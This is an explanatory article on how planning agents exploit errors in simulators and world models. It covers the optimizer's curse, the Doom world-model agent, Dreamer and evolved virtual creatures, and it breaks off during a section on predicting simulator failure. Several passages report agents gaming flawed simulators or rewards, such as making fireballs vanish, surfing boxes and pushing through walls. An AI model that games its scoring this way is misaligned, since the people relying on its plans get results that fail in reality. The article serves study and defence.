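# How planning agents exploit errors in their simulators and recommend plans that fail

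## Why the plan that looks best in a simulator tends to be overrated

A planning agent is a computer program that decides what to do by trying out candidate plans in a simulator, a model that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers have long written simulators by hand from the laws of motion or heat flow, and they now also train neural networks on recorded data to make such predictions. A simulated trial is quick and breaks nothing, so an agent can compare thousands of plans before anyone carries one out. Often the agent only recommends a plan, and a person, such as a doctor or a plant operator, decides whether to follow it. The recommendation is usually based on the plan's simulated result, but the highest-scoring plan is likely to do worse in reality than it did in the simulator.

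In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a stock of brick-compatible parts and motors and asked them to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as a ramp, a rope or a row of round bumps. The agents tested their designs in a physics simulator. The researchers then hand-built every design that passed and ran it on a physical copy of the course. For the bumps, one agent proposed a robot with spoked wheels. It crossed in the simulator, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. The simulator had overstated how well plastic grips the bumps. When the agent lowered that one friction value, the simulated robot failed as the real one had, and a redesigned robot then crossed the real bumps.

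By then the simulator had already been corrected once. Its first version took its physical values from public data about the parts, and 15 designs passed in it, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged and gears lifted out of mesh. A friction pin that held 24.5 newton-millimetres in the simulator held 4.5 in reality. An agent then refitted the simulator to bench measurements and videos of real runs. Even then, only 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course.

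### From simulation to recommendation

These agents work in a loop. The planner, which is the search procedure, generates a candidate. The candidate can be a fixed sequence of actions, like the timed motor commands of the robot on the bumps, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simulator runs the candidate step by step from some starting state, and one such run is called a rollout. A reward function, which people write to express what they want, assigns a number to each step, and the total is the candidate's predicted return. The planner repeats this for many candidates, often by altering those that have scored well so far, and the agent proposes the one with the highest predicted return to a person. If the person carries it out, the total reward it earns in reality is its actual return.

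A world model is a simulator trained on data, usually a neural network. It tends to make errors in different places from a hand-written simulator, but the argument below applies to both because the planner has only the simulator's output to work with.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a plan's performance in simulation and in reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a low-cost robot arm, reports that every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in nine of nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock away. Even so, comparisons between the policies in simulation held on the real arm. If a simulator overstates every plan by about the same amount, the best plan still ranks first, and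 anyone who knows the usual overstatement can subtract it. Errors that differ from plan to plan are a harder problem, because the planner then chooses plans partly for how much the simulator overstates them.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes what happens when an agent picks the plan with the highest estimated value. Suppose each estimate is the plan's true value plus an error, and the errors average out to zero, so the simulator is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. The estimate for any plan named in advance is then right on average, but the estimate for the plan that wins the comparison is too high on average.

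Let B be the truly best plan and W the plan with the highest estimate. W's estimate is then at least as high as B's. B's estimate equals its true value on average, since nobody picked B for its estimate. So W's estimate is, on average, at least as high as B's true value, while W's true value is no higher than B's. The same steps show that the average overestimate is at least as large as the average loss from picking W instead of B, a result that *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states as a proposition.

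Suppose every plan is truly worth 0 and the simulator's errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winning plan's predicted return is then the largest error, which averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000. Its actual return is always 0. Each plan's estimate is unbiased, but the recommended plan looks better the longer the planner searches.

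Plans are seldom equally good, and the curse weakens when they differ. In their 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is 0.85 when all three have the same true value, 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.21 when they are two units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a mistake in the simulation model, so for a year the published figures considerably understated the curse.

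Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) applied the result to robotics in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* and called it the simulation optimization bias. Engineers rarely know a robot's exact masses and friction coefficients, so they sample several plausible settings and train the policy that does best on average across them. On average, the best score on the sampled settings again exceeds the best score attainable over the whole range of settings. Sampling more settings never increases the expected bias and generally reduces it. But the proof assumes that reality is another draw from the same range, so it doesn't cover effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a joint coming apart.

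### How more search can make the proposal worse

In the example with equal plans, the only harm from extra search is that it inflates the predicted return. Extra search can also lead to a worse choice when the simulator is accurate about some plans and poor on others. Suppose there are 100 well-modelled plans, each truly worth 1, with prediction errors of standard deviation 0.1, and 100 badly modelled plans, each truly worth 0, with prediction errors of standard deviation 1. The best-looking well-modelled plan will have a predicted return of about 1.25, and the best-looking badly modelled plan about 2.5. The planner will choose a well-modelled plan in fewer than one run in ten thousand. The user will almost always get a plan with a predicted return of about 2.5 that actually returns 0, although any of the well-modelled plans would have returned 1.

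The amount of search makes all the difference here. If the planner examines only one plan of each kind, the good plan wins 84% of the time. As the planner examines more of them, the averages move in opposite directions:

| Plans examined of each kind | Predicted return of the winner | Actual return of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.00 |

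The badly modelled plans in this example represent out-of-model plans, which lead to situations where the simulator has little or no basis for its predictions. Robotics and machine-learning researchers worry about these plans most. An out-of-model plan can get the highest simulated score even if such plans neither are better nor look better than the rest on average, because the simulator's errors on them vary more widely and a long enough search will find one that it greatly overrates.

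This reversal happened with a real four-legged robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes an optimizer that searched in simulation for the gait that covered the most ground in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1.29 m in simulation but only 0.41 m on the real robot. The simulator modelled foot slippage poorly, and the highest-scoring gaits were dynamic, unstable ones that relied on slipping. The researchers then made the optimizer also favour gaits that the simulator was likely to predict accurately. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) reports that the resulting gait scored lower in simulation, at 1.19 m, but walked 1.09 m in reality. A planner that chose by predicted return alone would have rejected this gait, even though it walked more than twice as far as the higher-scoring ones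 did on the real robot.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of search length in *CriticJEPA*. They tested H-JEPA, an existing planner that uses a world model to steer a simulated ant-like robot through a maze and improves each plan in up to 90 small steps. Using a physics engine to stand in for reality, they executed the plans after different numbers of steps. The error remaining at the end of the executed plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, even over the last 60 steps, when the executed plans got slightly worse. The gap between executed and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

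A further test in the same work suggests why. When the world model ranked sets of eight action sequences taken from recorded data, it picked the best one 27% of the time, about twice the rate of chance. When it ranked eight plans that were each produced by a long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. A world model may therefore help rank ordinary plans but not the plans found by searching against it. Most accuracy tests use ordinary plans, so they would miss this problem.

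Planners do not always exploit simulator errors to a noticeable degree. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link arm must swing itself upright, and finds only small differences. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which gives errors little time to build up. The explanation is plausible, although the result comes from one fairly simple task. It gives little reason to expect similarly small errors in proposals that a person must accept or reject as a whole, such as a design for a robot.

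### Shrinking the estimates, and what that requires

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to stop treating the estimate as the answer. One begins with a prior, a view of what plans of this sort are usually worth, and pulls each estimate towards it. The less accurate the estimate, the stronger the pull. In the simplest case, where values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the revised estimate is

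α × (estimate) + (1 − α) × (prior mean), with α = 1 / (1 + (s/t)²),

where s is the standard deviation of the error and t that of the true values. If the error is small next to the real differences between plans, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the error is large, α is close to 0 and the plan falls back to the average.

The true values of the 200 plans above have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so α is 0.96 for the well-modelled plans and 0.2 for the others. The correction lowers the estimate for the leading good plan from 1.25 to about 1.22 and the estimate for the leading bad plan from 2.5 to 0.9. The planner now picks the good plan instead, and the person gets a value of 1. If all the errors had been the same size, the correction would have changed the forecast but not the choice, because every estimate would have shrunk by the same factor towards the same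 mean and their order would have stayed the same.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, tests the formula on simulated charities. Half of the charities were no better than the rest, but the estimates for them had errors four times as large. The uncorrected ranking put one of these uncertain charities first 93% of the time. Ignoring all of them would have saved nearly twice as many lives, and using the formula's shrunken estimates would have saved even more.

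But the remedy works in these examples because whoever set them up knew s and t. Suppose the engineers in the 200-plan example believed the error was 0.1 for every plan. Then α is 0.96 throughout, the leading bad plan keeps a score of about 2.4, and it still wins. The formula requires the size of the error for each plan separately. This matters most for plans that resemble nothing anyone has tried, where information about the error is scarcest. Some methods require less prior knowledge. Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose one for companies that run thousands of online experiments and keep the winners, with shrinkage that depends less on the choice of prior. But such companies have a long record of measured results to calibrate against, and a team with a new robot or a new patient may have nothing comparable.

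Errors in a simulator are also rarely independent. A wrong friction value affects every plan that relies on grip. As titotal notes, this correlation weakens the curse. In the extreme case, where all 100 bad plans share a single error, they beat the good ones only about one time in ten. But when they do, every bad plan looks excellent at once, and running the simulator again won't help because it will return the same wrong answer.

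### A wrong simulator, a wrong reward and bad luck

When someone follows a plan and it turns out badly, the simulator may have been accurate and the reward function may have specified the wrong goal. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the task of toppling a target domino, intending it to start a chain of falling dominoes. The robot could satisfy the literal wording by pushing the target over directly, so the researchers had to add a rule excluding such solutions. Without that rule, the simulator would have correctly predicted that the push topples the target, and the plan would have earned full marks in reality too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a plan scores well because the reward differs from what people want.

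Model exploitation occurs when a planner selects a plan because the simulator wrongly favours it. The reward function may be exactly right while the prediction of what will happen is wrong. (A later section defines model exploitation formally, using pairs of plans that a simulator puts in the wrong order.) A real trial with the same reward function distinguishes it from reward hacking. A plan that hacks the reward still scores highly in the trial but leaves people unhappy with the result, whereas a plan that exploits the model scores far lower than predicted. One plan can do both, and a more accurate simulator fixes only the model exploitation.

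A plan can also fail through bad luck. A plan with a true 90% chance of success fails one time in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence about the simulator that recommended it. A run of failures is stronger evidence. If the first 15 robots of Nehme and colleagues had each had even a 50% chance of crossing, all 15 would have failed about once in 33,000 such experiments. A physician treating one patient has no such run to examine, and a bad outcome after a sound recommendation can look just like one after an unsound recommendation.

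### Two meanings of "confident"

People call an agent confident in a plan when it predicts a high return, or when it states a high probability that the plan will work. Even in a perfect simulator, a plan can have a high predicted return and still be unlikely to work. For example, a plan that earns 10 three times in ten, and otherwise nothing, has an expected return of 3. It beats a plan that always earns 2, even though it usually fails. Similarly, the predicted return of 2.5 in the example of the 200 plans doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

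The planner of Liang and colleagues estimates each plan's probability of success. It keeps a range of possible values for things it cannot observe directly, such as the force of a fan or the time glue takes to cure. It draws many combinations of values from that range and simulates each plan under all of them. The estimate is the share of draws in which the plan succeeds. The agent executes the best plan only if it judges that share high enough. Otherwise, it revises the plan or runs an experiment first.

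A probability of success is more useful to a person than a bare score, but selection inflates it too. If 100 plans each succeed half the time and each is tested on its own 20 draws, the best will seem to succeed about 77% of the time. Testing the winner again on fresh draws removes that part of the inflation, but not an error that all the draws share. In one of the team's tasks, the robot lifts one of two glued blocks, but the agent's initial physics engine contains no glue. Until the agent adds some, the second block stays on the table in every draw, so the stated probability of that outcome is 100%, even though the real block will rise with the first.

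### Where the terms come from

Roboticists encountered the problem first and called it the "reality gap", a term that Cully and Mouret trace to 1995 work by Jakobi and colleagues. It means much the same as "sim-to-real gap" and covers any mismatch between performance in simulation and in reality, whatever the cause. Researchers who train their simulators on data also speak of "model bias", usually meaning the simulator's systematic errors, whether or not a planner encounters them.

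Model exploitation is narrower than either, since it requires a search that ends up favouring the errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the term to two papers from 2018 and 2019, but Mouret and colleagues had already described the idea in 2013. They remarked that nothing makes an optimizer avoid badly modelled effects that raise its score, while most engineers know roughly where their simulator is weak and keep away from those places. Exploitation requires no cunning, since a planner that only compares numbers and keeps the largest will do it. In the 2018 paper, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a game-playing agent inside a learned copy of the video game Doom.

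## A Doom player trained inside a learned copy of the game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent that learned to play one level of Doom without practising in the game itself. In this level, Take Cover, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stay put. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the level. The researchers had both the real game and their learned copy, so they could compare each agent's predicted return with its actual return.

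### Three networks and 10,000 random games

The agent had three parts. An image encoder compressed each frame of the game into a code of 64 numbers. A recurrent predictor, a neural network that carries memory from one step to the next, predicted the next code from the current code and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player was about to die. A controller, which was a single linear formula, chose the action. It had only 1,088 weights, compared with 4.4 million in the encoder and 1.7 million in the predictor.

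Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. They trained the encoder on the frames and the predictor on the resulting sequences of codes. The predictor then replaced the game. For each action, it output the next code and whether the player died. An evolutionary search ran 64 controllers at a time in this copy, scored each by its average survival time over 16 games, and moved the next generation towards the better ones. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), states that the agent never trained in the real game, which was used only for the recordings and the final test.

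The predictor produced a probability distribution over the code for the next frame, and the copy drew the next code from it at random. The distribution was a weighted mixture of five bell curves, which suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing.

### How the controller beat the copy

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing in some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed in others. Neither trick works in Doom. The predictor had learned from images how fireballs usually behave, but nothing in it guaranteed that a fireball would keep flying, and it could not keep the number of monsters constant.

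The reward function rewarded survival, which is what the researchers wanted, so this was model exploitation and not reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, makes the same distinction and lists the Doom agent among those that exploited a flawed environment.

One of the two reasons Ha and Schmidhuber give for the exploit is that the controller reached situations far from the training data, where the predictor was wrong. The training data were recordings of a random player, which survives for about 210 steps, or six seconds, so they contained few long games and little sustained, purposeful movement. Searching for a controller that survives longer leads to the kind of play that the recordings rarely covered.

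The other reason is that the controller received the encoded frame along with the predictor's hidden state, the memory it used to work out what came next. This was like letting a player inspect the game engine's memory as well as the screen. The search could therefore find movements that steered the hidden state away from values that would lead to a fireball.

Withholding the hidden state would have made the controller play worse. In a car-racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber also tested, a controller with access to the hidden state averaged 906 points, and one without it averaged 632. The hidden state carries information about what is likely to happen next, which helps a controller both play well and exploit the predictor.

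### What the temperature setting did

To make the copy harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted its randomness with a setting called the temperature, τ. It raises the weight of each bell curve to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to one. It also changes the curves' width. At τ = 1, the copy follows the predictor's own probabilities. Higher values make unlikely events more common, and lower values make them rarer.

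Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 1% chance of firing at each step, which would mean about 21 shots in a full-length game. At a temperature of 1.15 the chance rises to 1.8%, and at 1.30 it rises to 2.8%. At 0.50 it falls to about 0.01%, or one shot in every five games. At 0.10 the monster practically never fires.

The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and then ran them in the real game. The figures are average steps survived, with the standard deviation across games:

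| Temperature of the copy | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier agent on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

Anyone choosing an agent by its score in the copy would have picked the one trained at 0.10, which had a nearly perfect predicted return but the lowest actual return of the five. It survived for less than six seconds in the real game. It scored slightly below random play, and although that difference is too small to mean much given the spread, the agent had plainly learned nothing useful from training. The agent that did best in the real game, trained at 1.15, came fourth out of five in the copy.

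At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the copy never fired, whatever the player did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum there, so the search had no basis for choosing among them and its winner was close to arbitrary. The copy overrated every policy, whereas the trick with the vanishing fireballs required a particular policy that the copy overrated more than others. The 0.10 row is the most dramatic in the table, but it is therefore poor evidence of how much damage exploitation does. The row at 1.00, where the copy used the predictor's probabilities unchanged, is more informative. At that setting the actual return was about a quarter below the predicted one, and the agent still beat random play by a wide margin.

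At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored higher in the real game than in the copy, because the copy's erratic fireballs had made it the harder of the two. Raising the temperature to 1.30 lowered the score in the real game. The copy was then so unpredictable that agents learned less from it, although the resulting agent played more consistently than the one trained at 1.15.

### Why noise is no general cure

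Noise helped in Doom because the predictor had been trained on recordings full of fireballs and still assigned them some probability. Raising the temperature brought back the fireballs that a low temperature had removed from the copy. The higher temperature also made their paths less regular, so a trick that depended on an exact sequence of predictions was less likely to work twice.

Noise can't supply an effect that the simulator doesn't model. In the previous section's example of the glued blocks, a physics engine without glue would still leave the second block on the table if someone added random jolts. Noise also doesn't always make a task harder. It did in Doom because the rare events were dangerous. In a game where the rare event is finding treasure, extra randomness could produce too much treasure and make a poor policy look good.

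Ha and Schmidhuber also could not have chosen the amount of noise using the copy alone, because scores in the copy fell at every increase in temperature, including the increases that improved the agent in the real game. They found the best setting, 1.15, by running agents in the real game. That is easy to do with Doom, but it means that their defence relied on the trials that a simulator is supposed to replace.

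Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need a different procedure, which repeats two steps. The controller plays in the real environment, and the predictor then learns from the new recordings. This gives the predictor data from the places the controller actually goes.

### The Dreamer agents

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach in a series of agents called Dreamer. In the first three versions, the policy trained only inside the world model but regularly played in the real environment. Hafner said on the podcast TalkRL in November 2025 that the new data from this play fixed flaws in the model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 was the first agent to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps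 of live play.

Later agents have needed much less live play for simpler games. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game. After one million steps in the real game, it earned 69.7% of the possible reward, compared with 53.2% for Dreamer 3 and 65.0% for human players.

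Like the Doom player, Dreamer 4 had the harder task of learning without practice in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model, which has two billion parameters, on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then improved by trial and error inside the model. The researchers then tested it in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent received the screen image, acted through mouse and keyboard, and followed a fixed list of subtasks from chopping wood to mining diamonds.

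The same episodes show what training inside the model added, because the researchers also tested the policy as it stood after imitation alone:

| Item obtained in the real game | After imitation alone | After training in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The diamond was the paper's headline result, but 0.7% is seven episodes, and experienced people find one in about 20 minutes on average. The iron pickaxe is better evidence that practice in the model carried over, with 290 successes against 169. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of web video, never made a pickaxe of any kind in the same test. All these scores come from the real game. They show that the training transferred, but measuring how much the world model overestimated the policy's performance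 would also require matching scores from inside that model.

The model had flaws that an agent could exploit. When a person played inside it, 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, worked as they should. But its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds. Hafner told TalkRL that a player who spent half a minute in a house would find a different landscape outside. The contents of the inventory sometimes changed too.

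Hafner also described an exploit much like the one in Doom. Minecraft players make a pickaxe from two sticks and three blocks of a suitable material. Inside the model, the agent tried kinds of rock that the real game doesn't accept, and got a pickaxe anyway. No player in the recordings had tried this, so the model had no example of it failing and extended the usual recipe to those rocks. A planner that relied on this reasonable guess could have produced a plan that would fail in the real game.

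### What replaced the noise

Dreamer 4's main defence was to penalise the agent for departing from a policy that imitated human players. This keeps the agent mostly in situations that the recordings cover, but it also discourages good moves that no player made. The penalty would not have helped the Doom agent much, because its recordings contained only random play, with no skilled behaviour to stay close to.

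Hafner and colleagues also controlled which recordings each part learned from. Half of the sequences in the training mix showed a player completing one of the tasks, and the policy learned to imitate those. The part of the world model that predicts what happens next learned only from the other half, which was sampled evenly from all the recordings. Otherwise, its training data would have contained too many successes, and it would have predicted success too readily. They also withheld the current task from this part of the model, so that only the agent's actions could directly influence its predictions. However, the policy still uses the world model's internal representations, as the Doom controller did.

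Fresh data from the real game remains the more direct remedy. In experiments left out of the paper, Hafner's team ran the trained agent in Minecraft, added the recordings to the training data, and trained again. According to Hafner, a few rounds made the model much harder to exploit, and the team could then relax the penalty considerably. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) also suggests that a modest amount of new data can be enough if it is well chosen. The paper reports adapting a smaller Dreamer 4 model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 recorded runs.

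*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) has since extended the method from Minecraft to the Atari game Boxing, again starting from a policy that imitates recorded play. World-VLA-Loop, a system for training robot policies, adds each updated policy's runs to the world model's training data. It does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations that a changed policy brings about, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey that describes the system. An independent check of Dreamer 4 was still incomplete in July 2026, when Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) reported that an open-source team had reproduced the world model but had not yet released the code that trains an agent inside it.

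## Robots trained in hand-written physics simulators

The learned copy of Doom went wrong partly because its recordings covered so little of the game. Engineers who write a simulator from the laws of physics avoid that problem, since those laws also hold for movements that nobody has recorded. But they have to simplify the laws to compute them quickly, and they have to supply numbers, such as friction coefficients, that they may not know. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that it was "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) quote this warning and test whether careful measurement could prevent such failures.

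### Too little noise and too much

The robot, a Khepera, was a wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects. In one task, it had to drive around a small arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In another, it had to drive towards a desk lamp. An evolutionary search produced the neural networks that controlled it. Each search ran 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, which would have taken the real robot 11 hours. The simulation took about 40 minutes for the obstacle task.

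The researchers based the form of each equation on physics and set its constants from measurements of the robot. For example, they modelled an infrared sensor as ten rays spread over a half circle. A ray that leaves the sensor at angle θ and meets an object at distance d adds cos θ × (a/d² + b) to the reading. Fitting this to real readings gave a = 3,515 and b = −91.4. They also measured how much the real sensors and wheels fluctuated.

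They then ran the search with no noise in the simulator, with the measured amount, and with double that amount, five times each for both tasks. They loaded the resulting networks onto the robot and gave each one two marks out of ten: one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and one for how closely the real behaviour matched. These are the averages:

| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match on the robot | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match on the robot |
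|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and there were only five runs, but the measured noise gave the best match between simulation and reality on both tasks. Individual networks show why. In simulation, one that evolved without noise always turned exactly ninety degrees, so the robot lapped the arena forever without touching anything. The real robot's turns varied, so it drifted off that route and ran into obstacles because its network was blind to one side.

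Doubling the noise created a different error to exploit. One network steered towards the lamp with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received too little light to turn the wheels. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real sensors fluctuated less, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The network scored seven for quality in simulation and two for how well the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. Extra noise made exploits harder in Doom, but here the search found a controller that needed the extra noise to work.

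### Where the errors lie

The Khepera was an easy robot to simulate, as Jakobi and colleagues acknowledged. It rolled on two accurately controlled wheels and rarely touched anything except the floor. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, survey the simplifications that cause trouble for more complicated machines:

| Part of the simulator | Common simplification | Behaviour of the real system |
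|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects touch at single points | Materials deform, and contacts switch between sticking, slipping and separating |
| Friction | A simple rule with fixed coefficients | Friction varies with sliding speed and from place to place |
| Motors | Torque follows the command instantly and in proportion | Torque lags, gears have play, and a loaded battery lowers the maximum |
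| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors depend on distance, surface and motion, and persist from one reading to the next |
| Time | Motion advances in separate steps | Motion is continuous, and the errors of each step can build up |

These errors affect some plans much more than others. A fast gait depends on the motor model far more than a slow, steady one does. Mouret and colleagues explain that unstable gaits, like those that failed on the four-legged robot in the first section, also magnify small inaccuracies.

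### How an integration error became a swimming stroke

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, some of them for swimming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers, traces a problem in this work to the simulator's use of the Euler method. This method, the simplest way of computing motion in steps, treats the forces and speeds at the start of each step as constant until the end.

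The program adds energy to a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, because it applies the pull from the start of each step for the whole step. As the part moves outwards, the spring's pull should grow during the step, so the program pulls too weakly and the part travels slightly too far. On the way back the pull should weaken, so the program pulls too strongly and the part arrives slightly too fast. If the part swings f times a second and each step lasts h seconds, every step multiplies its energy by 1 + (2πfh)².

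If a simulator takes steps of a thousandth of a second and models no friction, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. If the part swings ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. An engineer who tested the simulator on ordinary movements would see a small error and might reasonably accept it.

But the search kept whichever creatures swam fastest. A creature with a small, quickly twitching part got a little free energy and a slightly higher score, so it left more offspring. Those that twitched faster scored higher still. Sims ended up with creatures that swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. Swimming speed was the reward he wanted, and once he corrected the physics, the search found realistic ways of moving.

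Cheney and colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and move across the ground. Because a robot's design affected how accurately it was simulated, the search could increase the error by changing the design, and it favoured robots with only a few cells. The researchers raised the minimum size, adjusted the time steps and added damping at the ground.

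### Exploits of collision code and game engines

Some exploits depend on bugs. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) retells a case from the video game NERO, in which players put up walls to teach virtual robots to go around obstacles. The robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

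Agents trained with modern learning methods and physics engines still exploit simulator errors. Dharna and colleagues describe a hide-and-seek game that Baker and colleagues built in MuJoCo, a physics engine that roboticists also use. The players could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

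None of these creatures had a real body, so the anecdotes include no measured real-world failures. Their behaviour was also so absurd that anyone watching would notice it. Errors in friction or motor delay are harder to spot. A gait that relies on unrealistic slippage looks normal, and the spoked wheels of Nehme and colleagues looked like a sensible way to cross bumps. A person who watches the simulation before approving a plan would probably reject a robot that climbs walls but might well accept the gait or the wheels.

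### Measuring the robot

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which engineers run the real machine, record what it does, and adjust the simulator's constants until it reproduces the recordings. Jakobi's team did this for the Khepera. Among the brick robot designs from the first section that passed in simulation, system identification raised the share that also crossed the real course from zero to 66%.

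Refitting can only change constants that the simulator already has. If the program treats a flexible frame as rigid, no value for its mass or friction will make it bend. In such cases, engineers can train a neural network on the differences between simulated and real movements and add its corrections to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues list examples of such corrections for contact, unmodelled friction and the air forces on a fast drone.

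Engineers often model motors from recorded data because their lag, play and hidden control software are hard to describe by hand. They drive the real joints through many movements, record the commands and the resulting torques, and fit a model that predicts the torque from recent commands and joint positions. In the simulator, each command from the policy goes through this motor model before it moves the simulated leg. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) report in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that identifying the motors in this way allowed learned walking policies to work on real robots without further training.

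A learned correction is reliable only for movements similar to those in its data, though. If engineers record gentle movements and the search then finds a violent one, the motor model has to extrapolate, as the Doom predictor did.

### Randomising the physics

Domain randomisation is a way to train a policy when some physical values remain unknown. For each training run, the program draws the friction, masses, delays, sensor noise and other properties at random from chosen ranges. It searches for the policy with the highest average return over all these simulated versions of the world.

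This discourages tricks that depend on one particular setting. Suppose a trick scores 10 in the original simulator, where an ordinary gait scores 6. If the trick works in only one of five randomised versions and scores nothing in the rest, its average falls to 2, and the ordinary gait wins. But a trick that scores 50 when it works would still win, because it would average 10. Free energy of the kind Sims's swimmers found can produce scores that high. Varying the friction also does not remove a bug in the collision code, because the bug is present in every version.

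Ranges that are too narrow may not cover the real robot, but a simulation that varies more than the real world can also cause problems, as it did with the double-noise Khepera. Researchers have therefore tried widening the ranges gradually as the policy improves, or estimating them from real recordings.

Frey and colleagues point out that even with good ranges, the policy becomes a compromise that suits many possible robots and isn't the best for any of them. A policy trained for both ice and carpet may walk cautiously on carpet. Rapid motor adaptation addresses this by estimating the physics while the robot moves. During training, the simulator supplies the true values, such as friction and payload, and a second network learns to infer their effect from the robot's recent movements. On the real robot, the policy uses this running estimate to adjust the gait.

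### Predicting where the simulator fails

In their 2012 transferability approach, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux left the simulator unchanged and trained a second model to predict which simulated behaviours would fail on the robot.

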